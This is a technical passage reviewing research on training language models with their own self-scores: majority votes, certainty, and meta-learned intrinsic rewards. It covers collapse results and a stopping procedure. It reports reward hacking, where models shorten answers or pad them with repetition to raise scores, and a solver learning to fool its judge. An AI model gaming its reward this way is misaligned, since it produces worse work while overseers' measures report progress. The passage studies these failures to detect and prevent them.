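Huang and colleagues explain these gains as a saving in computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching a vast number of possibilities. The usual shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step but can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two endings, so each full answer has probability 0.30. After B, it continues the same way 95% of the time, so that answer has probability 0.38. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it never finds the most probable answer.

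Best-of-N sampling searches more thoroughly by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest self-score. If the best answer has a probability of 5%, it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Sharpening does this search during training. The model trains on the winning answers until it usually produces such an answer on the first attempt, so later users don't need 59 draws.

Huang and colleagues base their theory on the simplest self-score, the log-probability of the whole answer under the original model. They call this score stylised, and their guarantees concern how well training finds the highest-scoring answer. It is a separate assumption that this answer is correct. That assumption was often reasonable in their experiments, where picking the most probable of 50 samples beat greedy decoding on many combinations of models and tasks.

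The main limit is coverage, which is how often the original model already produces its highest-scoring answer y*:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

If one prompt's best answer has probability 1/2 and another's has probability 1/1,000, C is the average of 2 and 1,000, or 501, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least roughly in proportion to C. The bound applies to methods that can only draw answers from the original model and look up their probabilities. Best-of-N training nearly matches this bound.

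That guarantee also assumes that the trained network can represent the best-of-N behaviour. The basic reinforcement learning version further requires a clear margin between the most probable answer and the runner-up, because otherwise the reward barely distinguishes them. A variant that deliberately explores new answers can overcome poor coverage, but only if the model class has enough additional structure. The coverage result means that self-training is a poor way to reach answers the model almost never gives.

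### What a majority vote does to one problem

For the majority vote, He and colleagues work out the effect of an update exactly, using an idealised learner. This learner maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

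where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective for a given prompt turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

With the majority vote as r, and p as the total probability of the majority answer, moving all the way to π* changes p to

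p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p), or equivalently p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, the eight-answer example develops like this:

| Full updates | 12 (wrong) | 15 (correct) | 9 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
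| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The correct answer stays exactly twice as probable as the 9 throughout, because the vote treats all minority answers alike.

The table assumes that each round measures drift from the model the previous round produced. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, a full update would have the same target every time, and 12 would stop at 0.82. But a fixed reference helps only if the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, the stopping point is 0.99997.

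### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues also state a theorem that if training continues in this way, p converges to 1 and the model ends up giving only its initial majority answer. In the main text they assume that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every step. Those assumptions don't guarantee that p converges to 1. For example, the sequence pₖ = 0.9 − 0.275/2ᵏ starts at 0.625 and rises at every step, but it never passes 0.9.

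The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition. Real training takes only a small step towards π* at a time. Let ηₖ be the share of the distance that step k covers. The proof requires ηₖ to stay above some fixed positive number, η_min. In the counterexample, ηₖ shrinks towards zero, so p levels off before it gets near 1.

One line of the proof also needs repair. Write ε = 1 − p for the remaining distance from certainty and α = e^(1/β). Each step then gives

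εₖ₊₁ = εₖ · (1 − ηₖ · h(εₖ)), where h(ε) = (α − 1)(1 − ε) / (α − (α − 1)ε)

To show that ε keeps shrinking, He and colleagues replace h(εₖ) with its value at ε = 0. But h is largest there, so the replacement overstates how much ε shrinks and gives a bound in the wrong direction. Using h(ε₀) instead fixes the proof. Since ε only falls, h(εₖ) is never smaller than h(ε₀), so each step multiplies ε by at most 1 − η_min · h(ε₀). This factor is below 1, so p does converge to 1.

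The convergence rate in the main text, a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, applies only to full updates. With β = 1, each full update eventually removes about 63% of the remaining distance, while an update that goes only a tenth of the way removes about 6%.

The assumption of a stable majority can also fail, because votes are random samples and the correct answer can win by chance, mostly early in training. With the example's starting probabilities, the correct 15 would win an eight-answer vote outright about 7% of the time. After one full update towards 12, that falls to about 0.3%.

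He et al. tested the prediction on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 attempts per vote so that chance had little effect. The majority answer to each problem made up 6.6% to 15.1% of the attempts at the start and 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

The theorem covers only majority votes. For certainty scores, He and colleagues sketch a proof that applies when a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, the score used in Intuitor, so the broader claim that every intrinsic reward sharpens the model rests partly on experiments.

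### Training on one problem at a time

The theorem assumes a separate model for each problem. He et al. approximated this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems. Each run lasted 100 passes, with eight attempts per pass and the trajectory-level certainty score as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer.

Training changed whether that answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the verdict it had started with.

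On the two corrected problems, the greedy answer was wrong, but the attempt with the highest reward was usually right. Sharpening should help in such cases because the model rates the better answer above the one greedy decoding produces. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward attempt alternated between right and wrong.

He et al. also picked six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong and again trained on each one alone. They then tested the model on two problems it hadn't trained on. In every run, its greedy answers to both went from wrong to right, even though the training had reinforced errors.

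A likely reason is that training on one problem also makes the model more decisive on others, which helps wherever its preferences are already sound. But the two test problems were favourable cases, because self-training had corrected both in the earlier experiment. The result shows that bad rewards on one problem can help on another, but not how often. In a somewhat broader test, the model trained on 32 problems whose majority votes were nearly all wrong, and its accuracy still rose on two separate competition tests.

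These results fit Wilson and colleagues' finding that most of the change on any one problem comes from training on the others. A self-score that is wrong on the practice problems may still do some good, and accuracy on those problems doesn't rule out harm elsewhere if the model is confidently wrong there. Designers should therefore check the self-score on a sample that includes the kind of work the agent will eventually do.

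### Judging open-ended work

A program can mark every task discussed so far in this section. Much of the work people would like to give agents has no such automatic check, and a model's judgment may be far worse there. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments the researchers made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs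 of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels on 77% of these pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, but only at its highest reasoning effort. At low effort it matched 48%. None of the other 18 models was distinguishable from chance. Even 60% is only just above what guessing could produce on 92 pairs, and with 19 models compared, one might well score that high by luck.

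Several of the models at chance level, including Anthropic's Opus 5, came out after Fable 5, so the comparison is no evidence that general progress is fixing the problem.

Some of the models' errors follow a pattern, which matters more for training than the error rate alone. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. An agent trained on these judgments could learn to echo the question instead of planning better research.

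The expert labels also have weaknesses. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes for the first reading of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, which supports the objection. The labels also record only what experts prefer, since nobody carried out the projects to see which proposals led to useful results. Most of the models judged another model's proposals, so the benchmark tests the skill that self-judgment needs but not self-judgment itself.

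Models do much better when the work itself provides feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them choose experiments, see the results and choose again. A separate program wrote the code, so the comparison mainly measured skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so feedback may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a model can learn from an experiment that its idea was bad, which it can't learn by rereading the proposal.

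### A check before training

Before using a self-score as a reward, a designer can test it on a small labelled sample of problems from the intended task. The designer has the model make several attempts at each problem, scores them exactly as training would, and then marks each attempt right or wrong. Marking short answers takes little work, because one reference answer is enough to mark every attempt at a problem.

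The most useful figure is the ranking accuracy. Pair each correct attempt with each wrong attempt at the same problem, count how often the correct one has the higher self-score, and count a tie as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means the self-score carries no information. The eight answers contain two correct attempts and six wrong ones, which makes twelve pairs:

| Self-score | Correct attempt ranks higher | Ties | Ranking accuracy |
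|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Cluster share | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Certainty (invented figures) | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |

The comparison has to stay within each problem. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to all eight attempts at an easy problem, seven of them correct, and 0.3 to all eight attempts at a hard problem, one of them correct. Pooling the sixteen attempts gives a ranking accuracy of 0.88, which looks excellent. Within each problem it is 0.5, so the model would learn nothing from these scores in group-relative training.

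About 100 problems that each have both right and wrong attempts are enough for a first decision. The standard error of the average is then at most 0.05, so a true ranking accuracy of 0.6 would be about two standard errors above chance. Majority votes need a sample this large more than most scores do, because they tend to rank a problem's attempts either very well or very badly.

An average can hide the errors that training would amplify most. In the example, the certainty score has a ranking accuracy of 0.83, but the answer it scores highest is wrong. The designer should therefore also apply the planned filter or reward to the sample, calculate the generation-verification gap, and read the wrong attempts with the highest self-scores. If these share a topic, a style or a mistaken method, they are more worrying than the same number of unrelated slips. For a written judge, swapping the order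 of the answers and rewording the prompt will reveal preferences unrelated to quality.

If the ranking accuracy is near 0.5, the designer should change the score or collect labels for training. If it is reliably below 0.5, the score contains information but tends to rank worse answers above better ones. Song and colleagues note that the designer can then use a small labelled set to tune how the score weights answers, including by reversing it. The designer needs to confirm any such correction on fresh labelled problems.

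A good result before training may not hold once training changes the model. In Simonds and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the solver learned to fool a judge that had seemed reliable at first. The designer should therefore keep some labelled problems out of training and repeat the measurement on them as the model changes.

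## Training on the self-score and knowing when to stop

The fullest test of how a self-score holds up during training comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a majority vote among the attempts set the rewards. A parallel run used the true answers to set the rewards instead. They tested both models on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

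At first the model trained on votes did as well as the one trained on true answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its self-score kept rising. The share of rewards that agreed with the true answers fell as well.

He and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by tuning the training settings. The most damaging choice was to split each step's batch of 64 problems into many small updates, so that later updates relied on attempts and votes from an older version of the model. With one problem per update, training collapsed within 20 steps. Taking more attempts per problem also hurt: runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data, about 266 steps. A larger vote depends less on chance, but it also pushes the model more consistently towards the same answer.

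A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. A simpler reason may be that their penalty strength, 0.005, was very low. By the earlier formula, a full update at that strength could still multiply the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰.

Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. He et al. suspect the cause is a basic limit of the method rather than poor engineering.

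Sharpening alone can't explain how far accuracy falls. If training only made the model give its initial majority answer to each problem more often, accuracy would settle near the share of problems on which that answer was right. Yet He and colleagues trained seven models until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. Those models had almost certainly stopped giving the correct answer on some problems where it was once their majority answer. A way of answering that produces agreement on some problems can spread to others the model used to solve, because the same parameters are used for all of them.

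### How each score fails

He and colleagues also compared five self-scores on the same model, tuning each one separately. The scores failed in different ways, largely because of their formulas.

Every extra token lowers an answer's sequence probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer scores 0.005. The model can raise its score almost seventyfold by leaving out its reasoning, and its answers kept getting shorter during training.

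The two entropy-based scores had the opposite problem. He and colleagues divided both by the length of the answer, so padding can raise the score. A 100-token answer with an average entropy of 0.5 per token scores −0.5. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the next repetition is almost certain, with an entropy of perhaps 0.01 per token. Adding 300 tokens of repetition therefore improves the score to −0.13 without solving anything, and the models did learn to repeat themselves.

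He et al. suggest that averaging log-probabilities over the answer's length would probably fix sequence probability. But that average is their trajectory-level entropy score, one of the two scores that collapsed into repetition, so the change would replace the original failure with repetition.

Majority voting counts only the final answer, so shortening or padding the text doesn't directly raise the reward. The model can score higher only by giving the same final answer more often. Its performance declined slowly as wrong answers gained votes.

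Self-certainty also declined slowly. Suppose the model gives two plausible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, then shifts to 99.9% and 0.1%. Entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.008, so a model trained to reduce entropy gets a large reward for favoring one token. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with 150,000 tokens it rises by less than 0.0001. The model therefore has little incentive to choose between two reasonable continuations. Self-certainty was stable, but it also improved the model less.

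### Why small training sets are safer

Whether training collapsed depended largely on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

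This happened even though the model practised each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 38 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues propose that a small set teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they found that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. The difference is modest, and they measured it on the training problems, so it doesn't directly show how the model changed on other problems.

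The group-relative advantage probably contributes too. The model's attempts soon agreed with each other on nearly all of the 32 problems, so those problems stopped contributing to updates. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still differ.

These results support adapting a model to a small set of problems the designer wants solved, as Zuo and colleagues did with majority voting. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, accuracy and agreement both rose and then levelled off. The model also improved on AIME 2024. The designer mainly needs good answers to those 40 problems, so it matters less if the model learns nothing general.

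Even then, a better average can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each test problem through majority-vote training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet 53.8% of the problems ended up in what they call the degraded category. The average rose because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Stronger models had smaller degraded shares, with only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

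Lin and colleagues also report that degraded problems outnumbered newly learned ones by 31 to 1 overall. This ratio probably overstates the damage, because they describe learning as going from being unable to solve a problem to solving it, while a drop in accuracy seems to be enough for a problem to count as degraded. Their more useful finding is that performance on degraded problems rarely recovered.

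### Predicting which models will train well

If every model eventually collapses, the time it takes might be useful for comparing models. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the true ones, and propose it as an efficient way to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with labels.

They tested the idea on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate over 256 attempts with its success rate on one. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These figures form two groups, so the test is better evidence that the measure separates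 weak candidates from strong ones than that it can rank the strong ones.

He and colleagues estimate that full training runs on all seven models would use 6.66 billion tokens, while measuring the collapse steps would use 1.19 billion, a 5.6-fold saving. The smaller figure assumes 32 problems per step; with the paper's default of 64, the saving would be about 2.8-fold.

He and colleagues list the measure as requiring no ground truth, but their formula for reward accuracy compares each vote-based reward with one computed from the true answer. Someone without the answers could run the training, which uses no labels, but couldn't tell when reward accuracy crossed the 1% threshold. He and colleagues give no label-free substitute in the section that introduces the measure. A modest labelled sample would be enough to detect such an extreme collapse, so the method is better described as needing few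 labels than as needing none.

Awkwardly for the measure, they also found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, as did a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative compared with its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. A designer who chose purely by time to collapse would pick the smaller model in both cases. The measure estimates how much a model will gain from training, not how good it will be afterwards.

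### Other models and subjects

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested self-scores on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Training on 1,024 problems with majority vote as the reward helped only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, and only in mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

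The self-certainty result looks much worse than the slow decline that He and colleagues found. Their comparison covered a single pass through 17,000 problems, while the 500 steps of 64 problems here amount to about 31 passes through 1,024 problems. The models and settings also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how long it is safe to train on self-certainty.

Rahman and colleagues found that reaching maximum reward quickly can be a warning sign. They trained models on eight mathematics problems with true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its peak reward, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Judged by a language model, many of Llama's correct answers didn't follow from the steps before them, which suggests memorisation.

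Rahman and colleagues trained a base Llama model on 52 billion additional tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its test scores. When the fine-tuning used final solutions without the reasoning, majority-vote training didn't improve the scores, even with the same additional pretraining. For a model that saturates quickly, better preparation before reinforcement learning may therefore be a better use of computation than a longer run.

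### A self-check that recovered

He and colleagues also tried a self-score based on checking. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, and each model checked its own expressions using a second prompt. This worked much better than rewarding confidence.

Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model found answers that its own checks wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the true success rate rose throughout. A rule that stopped training whenever reward accuracy fell would have ended a successful run.

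As in Simonds and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the result depended on the prompt. The base model failed with a short checklist but learned with a longer, strict prompt that told it not to look for a new solution and to reject anything that wasn't an arithmetic expression. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%. Countdown answers are unusually easy to check, so a recovery there doesn't mean that a model judging essays would correct itself.

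### When random rewards also work

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the self-score caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some that carried no useful information. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
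| Agreement with a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Correct answer format | 13.8 |

Majority voting scores far above the untrained model but only 5.7 points above the coin-flip reward. Several of the self-scoring methods described earlier reported their largest gains on this model and test. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained nothing from uninformative rewards or got worse.

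Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it had no way to run the code. The solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code above 90%. Making the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

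They propose that the cap on each update causes random rewards to strengthen such habits. If the cap lets a token's probability grow by a fifth, a token at 50% can reach 60%, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Likely behaviour can therefore gain more probability, even when the rewards average to zero. When they removed the effect of the cap, the reliable gain disappeared.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the model had already seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did so for none of the problems in a test published after its training.

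Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have appeared in any training data. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. This is strong evidence that memory inflated the MATH-500 results, but weaker evidence that it fully explains them, because long arithmetic expressions may not benefit from the same habits as competition problems.

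The starting scores were also a problem. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the cap on updates is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, though it makes the model more certain. They also report that random rewards improve Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba family, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. But their experiments rely mainly on MATH-500, so they can't fully separate improved reasoning from improved recall.

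*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then strengthen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question still open because the studies used different prompts, models and update caps.

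A designer can act without settling this question. A run with coin-flip rewards shows how much the model improves without any information from the self-score, and using problems newer than the model reduces the influence of memory. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing any method on several model families. The early rise in accuracy may owe less to the self-score than it seems to, but none of this casts doubt on the later fall that He and colleagues observed.

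### A stopping procedure

No fixed number of training steps is safe for every model, so the designer should use the labelled problems held out of training to decide when to stop. About 200 problems is a reasonable start, preferably ones newer than the model. The designer also needs a separate audit set that is not used for this decision.

The designer should save the model and record the following at regular intervals, perhaps every 20 steps. Runs that make many small updates per batch need more frequent checks, since they can collapse within 20 steps.

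| What to log | Labels needed? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Self-score and accuracy on the held-out problems | Yes | The self-score rises while accuracy falls |
| Accuracy on each held-out problem | Yes | Many problems get worse behind a steady average |
| Share of rewards that are correct | Yes | A lasting fall, especially if accuracy also stops rising |
| Answer length and repeated phrases | No | Answers keep shrinking, or grow through repetition |
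| Final answers across different problems | No | The same answer appears on unrelated problems |
| Vote shares and changes of the majority answer | No | Disputed votes suddenly settle |

The last row draws on Lin and colleagues' flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their experiments, the flip rate fell before accuracy visibly did. For the Llama model on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the votes were still changing and 3.3% after they settled.

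Vote shares can help identify which answers to check. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. But votes can settle on a right answer as well as a wrong one, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* warns that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable. Label-free signs can therefore prompt an extra check, but they can't show that a run is healthy.

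The clearest reason to stop is a growing gap between self-score and accuracy. A single bad reading may be noise, so it is sensible to stop when accuracy falls more than 4 points below its best earlier result and the next check confirms the drop. If accuracy on individual problems typically shifts by 30 percentage points between checks, the average over 200 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The designer should also stop if the self-score has levelled off near its maximum and accuracy is flat. In Rahman and colleagues' eight-problem mathematics runs, models gained at most 3.3 points after their reward had saturated. If reward accuracy dips while task accuracy keeps rising, as in the Countdown run, training can continue with closer monitoring.

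After stopping, the designer should return to the saved version with the highest held-out accuracy, which may be much older than the one that prompted the stop. Picking the best of many versions favours lucky ones, so the final comparison with the original model and the coin-flip run should use the audit set. If no version clearly beats both, the results don't justify training on the self-score. Restarting from the best version with the same score and data will probably lead to the same collapse, so the designer should change the score, use fewer problems or add true labels for well-chosen cases. Adding such labels substantially reduced collapse in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026).

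## Learning the internal reward from the results it produces

In the experiments above, designers fixed a self-score in advance and watched for the point where it stopped tracking accuracy. They can instead adjust an internal reward according to how much extrinsic reward it leads the agent to earn. Researchers have developed this idea mostly in small simulated worlds and video games, where calculating the extrinsic reward takes almost no computation.

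### The optimal reward problem

An animal's evolutionary success depends on its descendants, but hunger, thirst and curiosity drive its daily behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which internal reward would make a learning agent most successful by an outside measure. In symbols, the optimal reward is

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from the reward r during its lifetime, and F scores that history by what the designer wants. The average runs over the environments the agent might face.

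In one of their simulations, an agent earned points only by eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 internal rewards. Every one that beat the best reward based only on food also penalised thirst, although drinking earned no points. The penalty had to be small, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

If the extrinsic reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward, since it would already find the best policy. A different reward helps real agents because they have short lifetimes, plan only a few steps ahead or misunderstand their surroundings.

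A foraging experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned with a model that ignored its earlier observations, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

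A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird hadn't recently taken from the same position. With it, the bird ate about 409 worms. That is almost 400 times as many as with the reward for eating alone, but only about seven times as many as with random movement, which is a fairer baseline.

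The best internal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's simulation, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait for fish worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. In lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit, so the best internal reward encouraged eating worms and penalised eating fish. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms. Agents that learned from the designer's reward did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

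A designer therefore has to judge an internal reward by training an agent on it and measuring the extrinsic result, not by how closely it resembles the extrinsic reward. Sorg also found that the point at which fishing became worthwhile depended on how often the agent acted at random, so a reward that suits one agent may not suit another.

### Two nested loops

These early studies mostly tried candidate rewards one by one, which is impractical when the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG, a method that instead adjusts the reward's parameters in small steps in the direction that improves the extrinsic result.

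Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η those of the internal reward. The inner loop trains the policy:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_ex+in(θ)

Here J_ex+in is the expected total of the extrinsic reward plus λ times the internal reward, and α is the step size. The outer loop adjusts the internal reward to increase the extrinsic total alone:

η′ = η + β ∇_η J_ex(θ′)

The internal reward can affect the extrinsic total only by changing the policy, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

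∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The factor ∇_θ′ J_ex measures how a change in the updated policy would affect the total extrinsic reward, and ∇_η θ′ measures how a change in the internal reward would affect that policy. Researchers call the product a meta-gradient because it passes through another gradient step.

Measuring the updated policy would normally require a new episode (one run of the task from start to finish). LIRPG instead reuses the old episode and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the update has made it.

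### One step by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0. The extrinsic reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The internal reward starts out wrong, with η_A = 0.2 and η_B = 0.6. For simplicity, the policy learns only from the internal reward, and both step sizes are 2.

The expected internal reward is p·η_A + (1 − p)·η_B. Its slope with respect to θ is

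p(1 − p)(η_A − η_B) = 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1

The policy update therefore gives θ′ = 0 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2, which lowers the probability of A to 45.0%.

For the reward update, the expected extrinsic reward is simply p′, the new probability of A. Its slope is p′(1 − p′) = 0.2475. The policy update was θ′ = 2 × 0.25 × (η_A − η_B), so each unit added to η_A would have raised θ′ by 0.5, and each unit added to η_B would have lowered it by 0.5. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.2475 × 0.5, about 0.124, for η_A and −0.124 for η_B. A step of size 2 moves each internal reward by about 0.25:

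| Stage | η_A | η_B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50.0% |
| After the policy update | 0.20 | 0.60 | 45.0% |
| After the reward update | 0.45 | 0.35 | 45.0% |
| After the next policy update | 0.45 | 0.35 | 46.2% |

The internal reward now favours A, and the policy starts to recover. The policy got worse first because the program can correct a bad internal reward only through its effect on the policy.

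### From one task to many lifetimes

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games. It beat the same learning algorithm without an internal reward on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. They tried up to 24 combinations of settings for LIRPG on each game and reported the best, while the baseline kept its default settings, so the comparison favours LIRPG.

They also trained simulated robots to move, withholding the extrinsic reward for 20 steps and then giving the total. LIRPG used the same settings for every robot and improved learning on four of the five, but did worse on a four-legged one called Ant. When the policy learned from the internal reward alone, it performed about as well as with both rewards on three of the five. The extrinsic reward still trained the internal reward, so the agent still depended on outside information.

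The 2020 lifetime method of Zheng and colleagues differs from LIRPG in several ways:

| | LIRPG (2018) | Lifetime method (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Training experience | One task, with policy and reward learning together | Many lifetimes, each with a new policy and a newly drawn task |
| Policy learns from | Extrinsic plus internal reward | Internal reward only |
| Input to the reward network | Current observation and action | The lifetime's history, including past extrinsic rewards |
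| Outer loop maximises | Extrinsic return per episode | Extrinsic return over the lifetime |

The Random ABC task shows why it matters to judge results over a whole lifetime rather than one episode at a time. A small room holds three objects, and each episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws the value of A between −1 and 1, that of B between −0.5 and 0, and that of C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for the lifetime's 50 episodes. On average, a first visit to A earns 0 and a visit to C earns 0.25, so an agent that maximises only the current episode's reward should always choose C, earning an average of 12.5 per lifetime. An agent that tries A once and C once, then keeps to the better one, would earn about 19.3. Judging each episode separately would discourage the first visit to A, because it earns less on average than a visit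 to C.

To recognise what the agent has already tried, the reward must depend on earlier episodes. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They also had to limit the computation, since a lifetime can include thousands of policy updates. They traced the internal reward's effect through only five updates at a time and trained another recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come:

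G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n} + γⁿ V(history up to t + n)

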